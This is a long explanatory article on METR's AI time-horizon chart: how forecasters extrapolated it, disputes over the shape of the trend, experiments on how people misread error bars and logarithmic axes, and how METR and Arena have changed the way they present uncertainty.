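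In February 2026 the error was instead to overestimate progress. Coast FM told readers that the newest result had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". The time horizon had risen from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in two and a half months, a doubling every 2.1 months. Anyone who extrapolated that rate would have predicted roughly 120 hours by September, three times what METR found for Astra.

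The newsletter Understanding AI was more careful in April, saying that nobody knew whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. It quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Results from later models suggest that the acceleration was real but smaller than Opus 4.6's result implied.

### Beyond the longest task

METR's January suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, but Sequoia extended the trend line to tasks that take a century. A century is 200,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year, nearly 13 doublings beyond the longest task in the suite.

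Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the tested range. Even within that range, Fithian and his coauthor found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty rises little with task length. Horizons should have grown unusually fast while models were crossing it. On the January suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 5.7 months. Over the next nine months, on harder tasks, it doubled about every 3.7 months. The flat stretch therefore can't explain the acceleration, and may have hidden part of it.

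It is also unclear what a long horizon means, because many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks, as Cotra suggests. If all long projects were, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and further growth in the horizon would matter little.

Cotra doubts that splitting a long project into smaller tasks would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Her colleague Tom has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days a team of people would need, so that a large but easily divided project wouldn't count as extremely difficult.

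### From a horizon to a date for general AI

A forecaster who uses METR's chart to predict when artificial general intelligence will arrive has to decide what horizon counts as general, at what success rate and in which kinds of work. METR's data don't answer these questions. Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. A 16-hour horizon on software tasks doesn't show that a model can do this.

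Suppose a forecaster defines general AI as AI with a horizon of one work month, about 167 hours. The table starts in November 2026 with Todd's forecast for the end of the year, a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 6 hours. The last row uses a field where horizons are 50 times shorter than in software, which is within the range Kwa gives for visual computer use.

| Requirement | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
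|---|---|---|---|
| One month of software work, 50% success | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One month of software work, 80% success | 4.8 | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| One month of work in the harder field, 80% success | 10.4 | early 2030 | late 2032 |

The dates range from 2027 to 2032, although every row uses the same chart. Changing the requirement moves the date by two and a half years or more, yet most arguments online are about the doubling time. The one-month threshold is also arbitrary, and using one year instead would add 3.6 doublings to every row.

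Forecasters who use more evidence also change their dates quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than keep a team of the best human ones. Before November, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. On November 10, all of them expected it in 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculated that the assessment implied AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much speedup by November.

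The different methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, and an error there would affect them together, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Cotra drew an even earlier date from the same assessment, superintelligence within a year, but called it a "naive extrapolation".

### Different curves through the same points

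An exponential curve has a constant doubling time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped (logistic) curve starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Numbers can be chosen so that all three look nearly identical for a year.

| Growth from a 5-hour horizon | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
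| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Faster: each doubling takes 8% less time than the last | 40 hours | about 640 hours | about 43,000 hours |
| S-shaped, with a ceiling of 500 hours | 37 hours | 196 hours | 419 hours |

After one year the curves differ by 7%, while a single model's horizon is typically uncertain by a factor of two. After three years the highest is about 100 times the lowest. The data therefore won't separate the curves until the forecast is nearly due.

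For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Moss later found that an accelerating curve fitted as well as a steady exponential. This doesn't contradict METR's result, because a curve can grow somewhat faster than an exponential without rising as sharply as a hyperbola.

METR rejects the S-shape for a different reason. It has seen no slowdown, and before one begins, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In the table, raising the ceiling from 500 hours to 5,000 would raise the value after one year only from 37 hours to 39.7. Growth must slow eventually, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI compensates. This is a reason to expect a slowdown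 at some point, but it doesn't justify forecasting one for next year, as people did when they assumed that the fast growth of 2024 would soon return to the old rate.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. The parameter *d* sets how much progress each doubling of the horizon requires compared with the previous one. If *d* is 1, every doubling requires the same amount, and with steady underlying progress the horizon never becomes infinite. If *d* is below 1 and the first doubling takes T months, the same steady progress produces infinitely many doublings in T ÷ (1 − *d*) months. When T is 4 months, that is 50 months for a *d* of 0.92 and 27 months for a *d* of 0.85.

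In an early version of the model, raising *d* from 0.92 to 1 under the default settings moved the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to some time after 2045. With a faster set of parameters, raising *d* from 0.85 to 1 moved the date from December 2027 to November 2034. These values of *d* are hard to tell apart from the record, because three doublings that take 12 months when *d* is 1 take 11.1 months when it is 0.92 and 10.3 months when it is 0.85. One noisy estimate could hide differences that small.

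The project's main argument for a *d* below 1 is that AI will eventually succeed more than 80% of the time at any task people can do, however long. Its 80% horizon would then be infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The argument is weaker if models fail because they make occasional mistakes rather than because the work is too hard for them. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error it can't recover from in each hour's worth of human work, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon therefore grows as an ordinary exponential, and it becomes infinite only if such errors stop completely. Long tasks are also harder than short ones, so METR's success rates alone can't show which kind of failure dominates.

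### The case against extrapolation

Critics can accept METR's measurements and still object to extrapolating from them. Their best argument is that the trend was measured on the kind of work AI companies concentrate on, and that nobody has established why the trend line is straight. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a company can hire data vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to write more training tasks in cybersecurity and machine learning, which made up an important part of the original task suite. The trend would then partly reflect which training tasks companies buy, and might end when they buy different ones.

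The critics also have evidence from messier work. Transformer notes that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and argues that this should have been the main result. Naam's comparison with real research inside AI companies is worse for *AI 2027* than for METR's trend. The scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's, while the estimates he derived from Epoch AI's index were 33 and 41 times as long.

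The trend did not slow as some critics expected. The horizon doubled faster after 2024 and kept growing when METR added longer tasks. Marcus objected that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance, but the 80% horizon also rose, from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 3 hours by April, though noise and METR's corrections may explain part of that increase. According to Todd, Marcus also called a July 2025 forecast of AI's coming success in mathematics "pure fantasy". Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem 14 months later, although formal validation could take several years.

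The record of extrapolated trends did not contradict critics who said the trend wouldn't carry over to other work. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The 30% ceiling on messy tasks is harder to assess. It comes from early-2025 models, and METR found that success on those tasks was rising about as fast as on tidier ones, so the figure shows that models lagged on messy tasks but doesn't show a limit on their performance.

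Naam's largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, may overstate the problem because they depend on his estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models' 80% horizon. In October, Todd thought METR's 80% horizon was on track to reach about 6 hours by the end of the year. If Todd is right, the ratios fall to about 30 and 40, and most of the difference comes from how Naam converts index scores into hours. A 30-fold gap would still be nearly five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current rate.

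Naam published his argument for slower forecasts on November 21, 11 days after Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. He used data from OpenAI and Google, while Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence came from Anthropic. Naam considers the objection that Anthropic may be further ahead, but outsiders can't check this from the redacted assessment. He wants Anthropic to publish the same information OpenAI already does about how its employees' tasks turn out.

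## Experiments on how people read uncertain charts

Forecasters who underestimated time horizons usually had METR's data and knew how to extend a trend. Many other people see only the chart, often as an image in a social media post, and have to work out for themselves what the error bars and the logarithmic axis mean.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how well people read AI benchmark scores, leaderboards or time-horizon charts. The closest study, *More than Marketing?* (2024), asked practitioners how benchmarks influence their choice between models. Practitioners still needed further tests, often their own, and many described a gap between the benchmark's task and how they would use the model. These findings are about how much weight practitioners give a score, not whether they read it correctly.

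*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a platform whose displays follow principles from cognitive science and psychology. The platform sums up each model in a plain-language "AI Nutrition Label" for people new to AI evaluation. Only a test with readers could show whether the label works. For now, the evidence comes from charts about other subjects, such as epidemics, elections and an invented sport.

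### Error bars

In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. They asked participants to adjust the figure until the difference between the averages was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded had severe misconceptions. They didn't adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from standard error bars, which are about half as long for the same data. They also overlooked the importance of whether the two averages were independent.

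A related mistake is to assume that two results can't differ significantly if their error bars overlap, as Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) note in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*. Suppose two AI models score 71% and 75.5%, with overlapping error bars that extend 3 points either way. If the bars are 95% confidence intervals from separate sets of questions, a gap above about 4.2 points is significant, so this 4.5-point gap is too. If the bars show one standard error, the gap would have to be about 8.3 points to be significant. AI models usually answer the same questions, so the researchers' mistake about independence applies to most benchmark charts.

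Even specialists in data visualization often omit the label readers need to interpret error bars. *Error Bars Considered Harmful* (Correll and Gleicher, 2014) found 46 papers from a leading visualization conference that displayed averages. Of these, 36 used error bars, and 22 left them unlabeled.

Correll and Gleicher then ran three experiments with 240 people recruited online in North America. In one, 96 people looked at averages with margins of error and judged how likely various outcomes were. Those who saw ordinary bar charts showed "within-the-bar bias": they considered an outcome more likely if it lay just below the top of the bar, inside the colored area, than if it lay the same distance above it. The bias didn't appear with symmetrical designs such as violin plots, which are widest at the most likely values. It could affect how people read the bar charts that AI companies publish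 at launches, but not METR's chart, which uses points.

Correll and Gleicher ran another experiment that is relevant to companies that put the margin of error in a footnote. They showed 48 people bar charts of a candidate's support in a poll and asked whether the candidate would do better or worse than a stated result. With error bars on the chart, people followed the poll in 92% of their judgments. When the margin appeared only in the text below, they followed it in 62%, yet they were more confident (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Everyone could still see the candidate's average, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. Correll and Gleicher think this version of the chart was too confusing. With only 24 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain.

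In the last experiment, people compared two candidates, two cities' snowfall or two funds. They picked the option with the higher average 95% of the time, whatever the chart design. Bar charts made them expect a somewhat larger win and feel slightly more confident, even when the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the chart design of an AI leaderboard affects how big a lead looks more than which model people think is ahead.

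### A precise average and an unpredictable outcome

A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know an average, but readers often mistake it for a measure of how much individual results vary.

Hofman and colleagues demonstrated this with an invented sport in which two players slide boulders across ice. A standard boulder slides 100 meters on average and a special one 104. Individual slides vary so much that a player with the special boulder beats an equally skilled opponent with the standard one only 57% of the time. The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and showed each one of two charts based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. One chart had 95% confidence intervals, which extended about 1 meter on either side of the average. The other had 95% prediction intervals, which cover most individual slides and extended 30 meters on either side.

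People who saw the confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw the prediction intervals. They were also willing to pay more to rent it, 80 "Ice Dollars" instead of 50, although its fair value was 17.5. Adding both kinds of interval to the text narrowed the price gap to 72 against 54.

The axis may have been part of the problem, since the chart with confidence intervals covered only 99 to 105 meters and made a 4-meter difference look huge. In a second experiment with another 2,400 people, Hofman and colleagues drew the same intervals on an axis from 70 to 130 meters. The average offer fell from 88 to 70, still well above the 52 offered by people who saw prediction intervals. A wider axis helps, but it doesn't show how much individual slides vary.

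AI charts typically show the precision of an estimate. On Arena's scale, a 57% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 50 points, and with enough votes the two models' intervals would be far apart. Nobody has tested whether people misread Arena's chart as badly as they misread the boulder charts, but if they did, they would expect the leader to win 86% of votes, which would require a lead of about 315 points.

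Readers could make a similar mistake with METR's intervals. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but that doesn't mean the model is safe to use on anything shorter than 5.3 hours. Its 80% horizon was under two hours, so it fails at more than a fifth of two-hour tasks.

Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments for *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* and found that even experts confuse how precise an estimate is with how predictable individual outcomes are.

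### Logarithmic and linear axes

Newspapers printed charts with both linear and logarithmic axes every day during the pandemic, which made them a natural subject for research on logarithmic axes. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of American COVID-19 deaths up to April 18, 2020. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a logarithmic one. The researchers asked in which of two periods deaths had increased more. About 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group.

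With data on an invented infection, the difference was even greater, 92% against 10% for the logarithmic group. A score of 10% is far worse than guessing between two periods, so most of that group must have misread the chart in the same way. They probably saw the line flatten and concluded that fewer people were dying, although the same distance stands for more deaths higher up the axis.

The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. On average, it expected 71,250 deaths a week later, while the linear group expected 63,429, according to the researchers' summary, *People do not understand logarithmic graphs used to visualize COVID-19* (2020). The actual number was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) likewise found that laypeople predicted growth less accurately from logarithmic charts,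 and that education reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result for predictions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. People generally guessed too low, but at the two slowest growth rates their guesses were clearly closer with a logarithmic axis.

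The studies differed in how they prepared participants and in the data they showed them. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic axes to their volunteers beforehand. The epidemics they showed also grew by an average of 31 to 38% a day, while American deaths in Romano's prediction task rose by 39% in a week. Fast exponential growth is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so people can extend it. Once growth slows, the line bends, and people who extend it too steeply will overshoot. This probably explains much of the conflict, though no study has varied the preparation and the data separately.

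The questions readers are asked also matter. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented daily case numbers for three countries and asked them to read it and make predictions from it.

| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
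| When did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students read the data better on a linear axis and recognized where the growth was heading better on a logarithmic one. Many read a point halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000 as about 500, when the right answer was 300. Computer science students were more confident than language students but did no better.

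METR's chart has a logarithmic axis and a nearly straight trend, so these results suggest that people can probably continue the trend quite well but will misjudge individual values and gains. For example, a reader could take a point halfway between the 1-hour and 10-hour marks to mean 5.5 hours, when it means about 3.2. Such errors matter because the chart's key idea, as Fithian and his coauthor write, is to anchor AI ability to an external scale.

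It is less clear whether the axis changes what people want governments to do. Romano and colleagues found that people shown the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues found no such effects among 2,500 Canadians (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, 2020). People who saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart supported staying at home equally and expected the restrictions to last about equally long.

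The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Romano's study, the effects on policy views were close to zero in the simplest comparison and became significant only after statistical adjustments. One adjustment was for how well people understood the chart, and because the axis strongly affected that understanding, adjusting for it may have distorted the result. Sevi and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the charts, and the Canadians they surveyed had largely made up their minds, with 54% giving the restrictions the highest possible support. People with settled views on AI may be just as unaffected by a chart's axis.

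### Growth that people underestimate

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In the Lithuanian experiment, the correct forecast for Czech cases on day 10 was 640. With a linear axis, language students predicted 282 on average and computer science students predicted 414. With a logarithmic axis, both groups overestimated. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues note that earlier studies had found the same overestimation, and that it may occur mainly when the curve is perfectly smooth. METR's points are scattered around their trend, so the overestimation may not occur with its chart.

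The range of the axis can make the bias worse. When Hutzler and colleagues extended a linear axis to 10,000 cases, as if to fit a more advanced epidemic on the same chart, people underestimated the three fastest-growing epidemics most. With a logarithmic axis, the range made no difference. A linear chart that combined software with visual computer use would have this problem. Time horizons for computer use are much shorter, so their line would lie almost flat at the bottom even if they were doubling just as fast.

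A short lesson can help. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed the students two slides of explanation, added labels and gridlines to the charts, and repeated the questions. With a linear axis, correct answers about the Czech trend rose from 61% to 93%. With a logarithmic axis, computer science students improved from 35% to 89% at reading Spain's cases, but language students improved only from 50% to 58%. No group answered twice without the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the questions. It is also unclear whether the explanation or the added labels and gridlines helped more.

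Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which describing growth by its doubling time instead of its growth rate significantly reduced the bias. METR usually summarizes its trend as a doubling time, which is therefore probably a good choice. "Doubles every four months" is easier to work with than the equivalent "grows by 19% a month" because a reader can count the doublings.

### Dots, shading and animation

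Several designs show uncertainty without error bars. A quantile dot plot turns a range of possible values into a fixed number of dots, such as 20 dots that each stand for a 5% chance. To estimate the chance that a model's horizon is above eight hours, a reader counts the dots above eight. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one randomly drawn result.

In their second boulder experiment, Hofman and colleagues tested an animation that showed 2.5 random pairs of slides per second. People who watched it offered 49 Ice Dollars for the special boulder, about the same as people shown prediction intervals and far less than the 88 offered by people shown confidence intervals. When the researchers raised the true chance of winning from 57% to 76%, estimates rose by about 10 percentage points with animation or prediction intervals, but by only 3 with confidence intervals.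 The animation suited the question because viewers could estimate how often one boulder beat the other by watching.

An AI leaderboard could use the same idea by showing a run of individual votes between two models. If the models were 7 points apart, the lower-rated one would win almost half of them. An animation of METR's chart would have to show either uncertainty in the horizon, with the point jumping up and down, or successes and failures on individual tasks. These are different kinds of information, and Hofman and colleagues tested only displays of individual outcomes.

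Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, compared intervals, smooth curves, quantile dot plots and animations, each with and without the average marked. Marking the average slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The researchers suggest that people may overlook the uncertainty and judge a difference by the distance between the averages. METR's chart also marks each estimate with a prominent point, but the effects in the study were small, and removing the points would make it harder to look up a model's time horizon.

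Correll and Gleicher recommend gradient plots, which fade out where values become less likely, or violin plots. People followed the data slightly more often with these than with bar charts, 88 to 89% of the time compared with 83%. But gradient plots rely on transparency, which screens reproduce differently, and people can tell only a few levels of it apart.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

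An evaluator might leave out a wide interval for fear of looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether stating uncertainty affects trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

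| Version | Trust in the number (1 to 7) | Trust in the report's writers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in the writers, while the verbal warning reduced both. In the second experiment, the warning again reduced trust in the number but not in the writers. *Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concluded that it is fine to give the public numerical statements of uncertainty. Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, because an imprecise figure deserves less weight.

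In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used an estimate that about 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 need hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. Showing the range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

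Kerr and colleagues also describe a conflicting study, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists. The question was about scientists in general, not the people who had produced the number. The study's use of a forecast is unlikely to explain the conflict, because Kerr and colleagues tested forecasts with another 2,309 people in Britain and again found that ranges had little effect.

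For AI evaluators, the results favor publishing an interval over saying only that a measurement is "extremely noisy", though people may not notice how wide the interval is. When Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people considered the number about equally uncertain each time, perhaps because they had no context for judging what counts as wide. The original range was only about 5% either way, whereas the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower one. Nobody knows whether a range that wide would reduce trust. An evaluator could help readers judge the width by adding that the data can't distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 20-hour one.

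### From epidemics to AI charts

Mistakes that both experts and laypeople make seem most likely to carry over to AI charts. Researchers misjudged error bars in their own fields, experts confused precise averages with predictable outcomes, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which professional ecologists read linear axes more accurately than logarithmic ones. AI engineers are therefore probably prone to such mistakes too, though they may learn more from a short explanation, as the computer science students did.

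The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to charts of AI capability. Correll and Gleicher presented the same kinds of charts as polls, snowfall forecasts or investment returns, and the subject alone significantly affected people's answers. Findings about trust may carry over better, because van der Bles and colleagues found that people's beliefs about contested topics such as climate change and immigration didn't alter how they responded to stated uncertainty.

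METR's chart also combines difficulties that these experiments studied separately. Its error bars are on a logarithmic axis, so for Opus 4.6 the part above the estimate looks about twice as long as the part below, although in hours it is eight times as long. Readers know what a death or a meter is, but a time horizon needs a definition, so they can read the number correctly and still misunderstand it.

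Screenshots probably make these misreadings worse. They often lose the caption, the definition and any button for switching to a linear axis, and a screenshot of an animation shows a single random frame. None of the experiments removed the explanation in this way. Participants also had to look at the chart and answer questions, while someone scrolling through posts may notice only that a line goes up.

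In a direct test, researchers could randomly assign people to see METR's full chart, a cropped screenshot, or the same estimates as a dot plot, then ask them how likely a model is to finish a two-hour task. The test wouldn't cost much. Hofman and colleagues paid participants 75 cents each in their first experiment, or about $1,800 for 2,400 people.

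## How evaluators have changed their presentation

The day after MIT Technology Review called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI, METR published a permanent page for its time horizons. By September 2026 the page had answers to eleven common questions, a warning about long horizons and a dated list of changes. Arena has changed how it shows ranks, and outside statisticians have proposed extra charts. Hardly anyone has tested whether these changes help readers, so most of the evidence is indirect.

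### Questions and answers

The questions on METR's page closely match the common misreadings. The first is whether a time horizon is how long an AI can act by itself, and METR's answer begins with "No". The answers took METR little effort, but they help only people who visit the page and keep reading below the chart.

The answers on METR's page do reach some readers. Thompson wrote his list of myths about the chart after talking to METR's employees and reading their explanations. But when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart two weeks after the page opened, newsletters still misread the model's time horizon. The answers don't prevent every misreading, and we can't tell from these cases how many they did prevent.

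METR explains the 50% horizon as the task length at which it would "predict with 50% confidence that the model could complete the task". This wording may create a new misunderstanding, because a reader could take the 50% as METR's doubt about its own measurement. It means that the model should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks of that length.

### A second success rate

METR also shows horizons at 80% success, which should stop people from saying that a model can "reliably" do tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon.

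The drawback is that the 80% horizon looks like a separate measurement. In a January note by Thomas Kwa, METR (2026) explained that both numbers come from one curve, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The new successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which makes it drop to 80% at a shorter task length. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model had become less dependable, although it had only improved.

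Kwa called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and would prefer a more flexible curve. METR kept the simpler curve partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand. It also had too few tasks to fit a more complicated curve, and its calculations already involved about 300,000 fits.

Alexander Barry's March note for METR found that fitting other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. It also found that predictions were best when every model had the same slope. In that case, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the 80% chart is just the 50% chart moved down. The 80% horizon is useful for showing that models are dependable only on much shorter tasks, but it is a poor way to find out which model is more dependable.

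METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But both horizons are read from the same curve, so they would tend to move together anyway, which weakens METR's argument. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require almost flawless tasks. If 2% of the tasks at every length were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and Kwa notes that METR would then estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

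### The 16-hour notice

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The notice is meant to keep readers from treating a point near the end of the task suite's range as precise.

The notice's single cutoff of 16 hours is easy to remember, but it suggests that every estimate below it is reliable. The intervals show that reliability declines gradually. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was below the cutoff but had a very wide interval. Two months before the notice appeared, Cotra wrote that she didn't take the 12 hours literally and that it was hard to tell capability levels apart in that range.

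"Unreliable" also leaves out the direction of the error. Readers would learn from "at least 16 hours" that the suite had run out of hard enough tasks. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a vague verbal warning reduced trust in a number much more than a numerical range did. This is only a weak argument against METR's notice, because the notice is more specific than the warning they tested and some loss of trust is appropriate here.

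### Corrections and old versions

METR's list of changes goes back to March 2025. Most entries record new models, but the one for March 3, 2026, reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." Readers of such a list can see that a published horizon can change even when the model hasn't. Admitting a mistake might hurt an evaluator's reputation, though nobody has measured whether it hurt METR's.

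The entry doesn't give the size of the correction or the models it affected. Barry gave both in a note 17 days later. By then, newsletters had spread the old figure for Opus 4.6, which METR's page had shown for 11 days before the correction. Cotra used the corrected figure two days after the change, but she works at METR. An entry such as "Opus 4.6: 14.5 hours → 12 hours, error in curve fitting" would be more useful to someone who has used the old number in a slide or article.

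METR also lets visitors switch between its original horizons and those from the larger suite of January 2026, which makes it easier to avoid comparing figures from different suites. But METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, so readers have to use the old figures for the other 19. Some of those were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to the tasks, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Most of the new estimates lie within the uncertainty intervals METR had already published for the old ones.

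### A range of ranks

Arena now shows two things next to each score. The raw rank is the model's place in order of score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of places the model could have, given every model's confidence interval:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of *other* models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

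For example, take three invented models:

| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,510 | 1,502 to 1,518 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,500 | 1,494 to 1,506 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,490 | 1,482 to 1,498 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

No model's interval is entirely above B's, so B could be first. A's and C's intervals both extend above the bottom of B's (1,494), so B could also be last. C can't be first, because the bottom of A's interval is above the top of C's.

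The rank spread helps readers who take first place as a clear win, because it shows immediately that B might be the best model. But Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is wrong in this example. A's and C's spreads both include second place, so A and C would count as tied even though their intervals don't overlap. The scores and intervals are a better basis for comparing two particular models.

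The spread is also cautious by design. To find a model's worst rank, Arena assumes that its true score is at the bottom of its interval and every rival's is at the top, which would hardly ever happen. In a crowded part of the leaderboard, even a precisely measured model can have a spread of 20 places because 20 others are about equally good, and readers could easily mistake the wide spread for a bad measurement.

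Nobody seems to have tested whether visitors understand the spread. In the boulder experiments by Hofman and colleagues, people judged a difference better when they saw how much individual outcomes varied, which suggests that Arena could also show the predicted share of votes. In the example, A should win about 53 of every 100 votes against C, so users may hardly notice the difference between them even if the ranking is certain.

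### Diagnostic plots

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with two other charts, both meant for readers who assume that every tenfold increase in a horizon is an equally large improvement.

The first chart shows each task as a dot, with its human time on the horizontal axis and its estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. A curve through the dots shows how well human time predicts difficulty. Where the curve is steep, longer tasks are clearly harder for AI, and where it is flat, a longer horizon may mean very little. To help readers judge the slope, a dashed line marks the steepness at which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty.

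The second chart shows how the chance of success changes from one AI model to the next, with one line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines are far apart, success depends heavily on task length. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so a model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 has improved only slightly at tasks of *any* length.

These charts are hard to read. The second uses a scale on which the steps from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% are all the same height, and Nguyen and Fithian concede that this scale is unintuitive and makes the exponential trend harder to see. They tested their curve on results it hadn't been fitted to, which supports the charts' numbers but doesn't show that readers can use them. For now the charts are tools for specialists, who can tell everyone else which jumps to discount. METR seems to accept the need for such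 checks, since Kinniment and colleagues included a section of robustness checks in their November update and an appendix called "Time Horizon Diagnostics".

### Checklists and retirement rules

Nguyen and Fithian also provide five questions to ask before trusting a horizon:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that readers care about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each model's ability describe the results well?
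3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and did someone measure it well?
4. Does human time predict whether AI will succeed?
5. Do equal differences in the horizon mean equal differences in ability?

Their two charts help answer only the last two questions. Asking the fourth has already revealed a bad use of the metric. When METR applied its method to other fields in July 2025, it found that human time had little to do with AI's success at understanding videos, and it questioned whether a time horizon made sense there. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian think the best unit may not be human time.

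A checklist is quick to publish, but people can tick every box without changing anything. Answers also vary from person to person. When Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers, reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. Questions with numerical answers leave less room for judgment. It is easy to answer yes to "Are the human times reliable?", but if the question were "How many of the tasks over eight hours have measured times?", the answer for METR's January suite would have been 5 of 31.

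A retirement rule states in advance when to stop using a benchmark to compare the best models. It would prevent headlines about tiny leads near the ceiling, but it has to specify how to calculate saturation as well as the threshold. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index can be very high or very low for the same scores, depending on how the standard error is calculated, so a test could be retired or kept under the same threshold.

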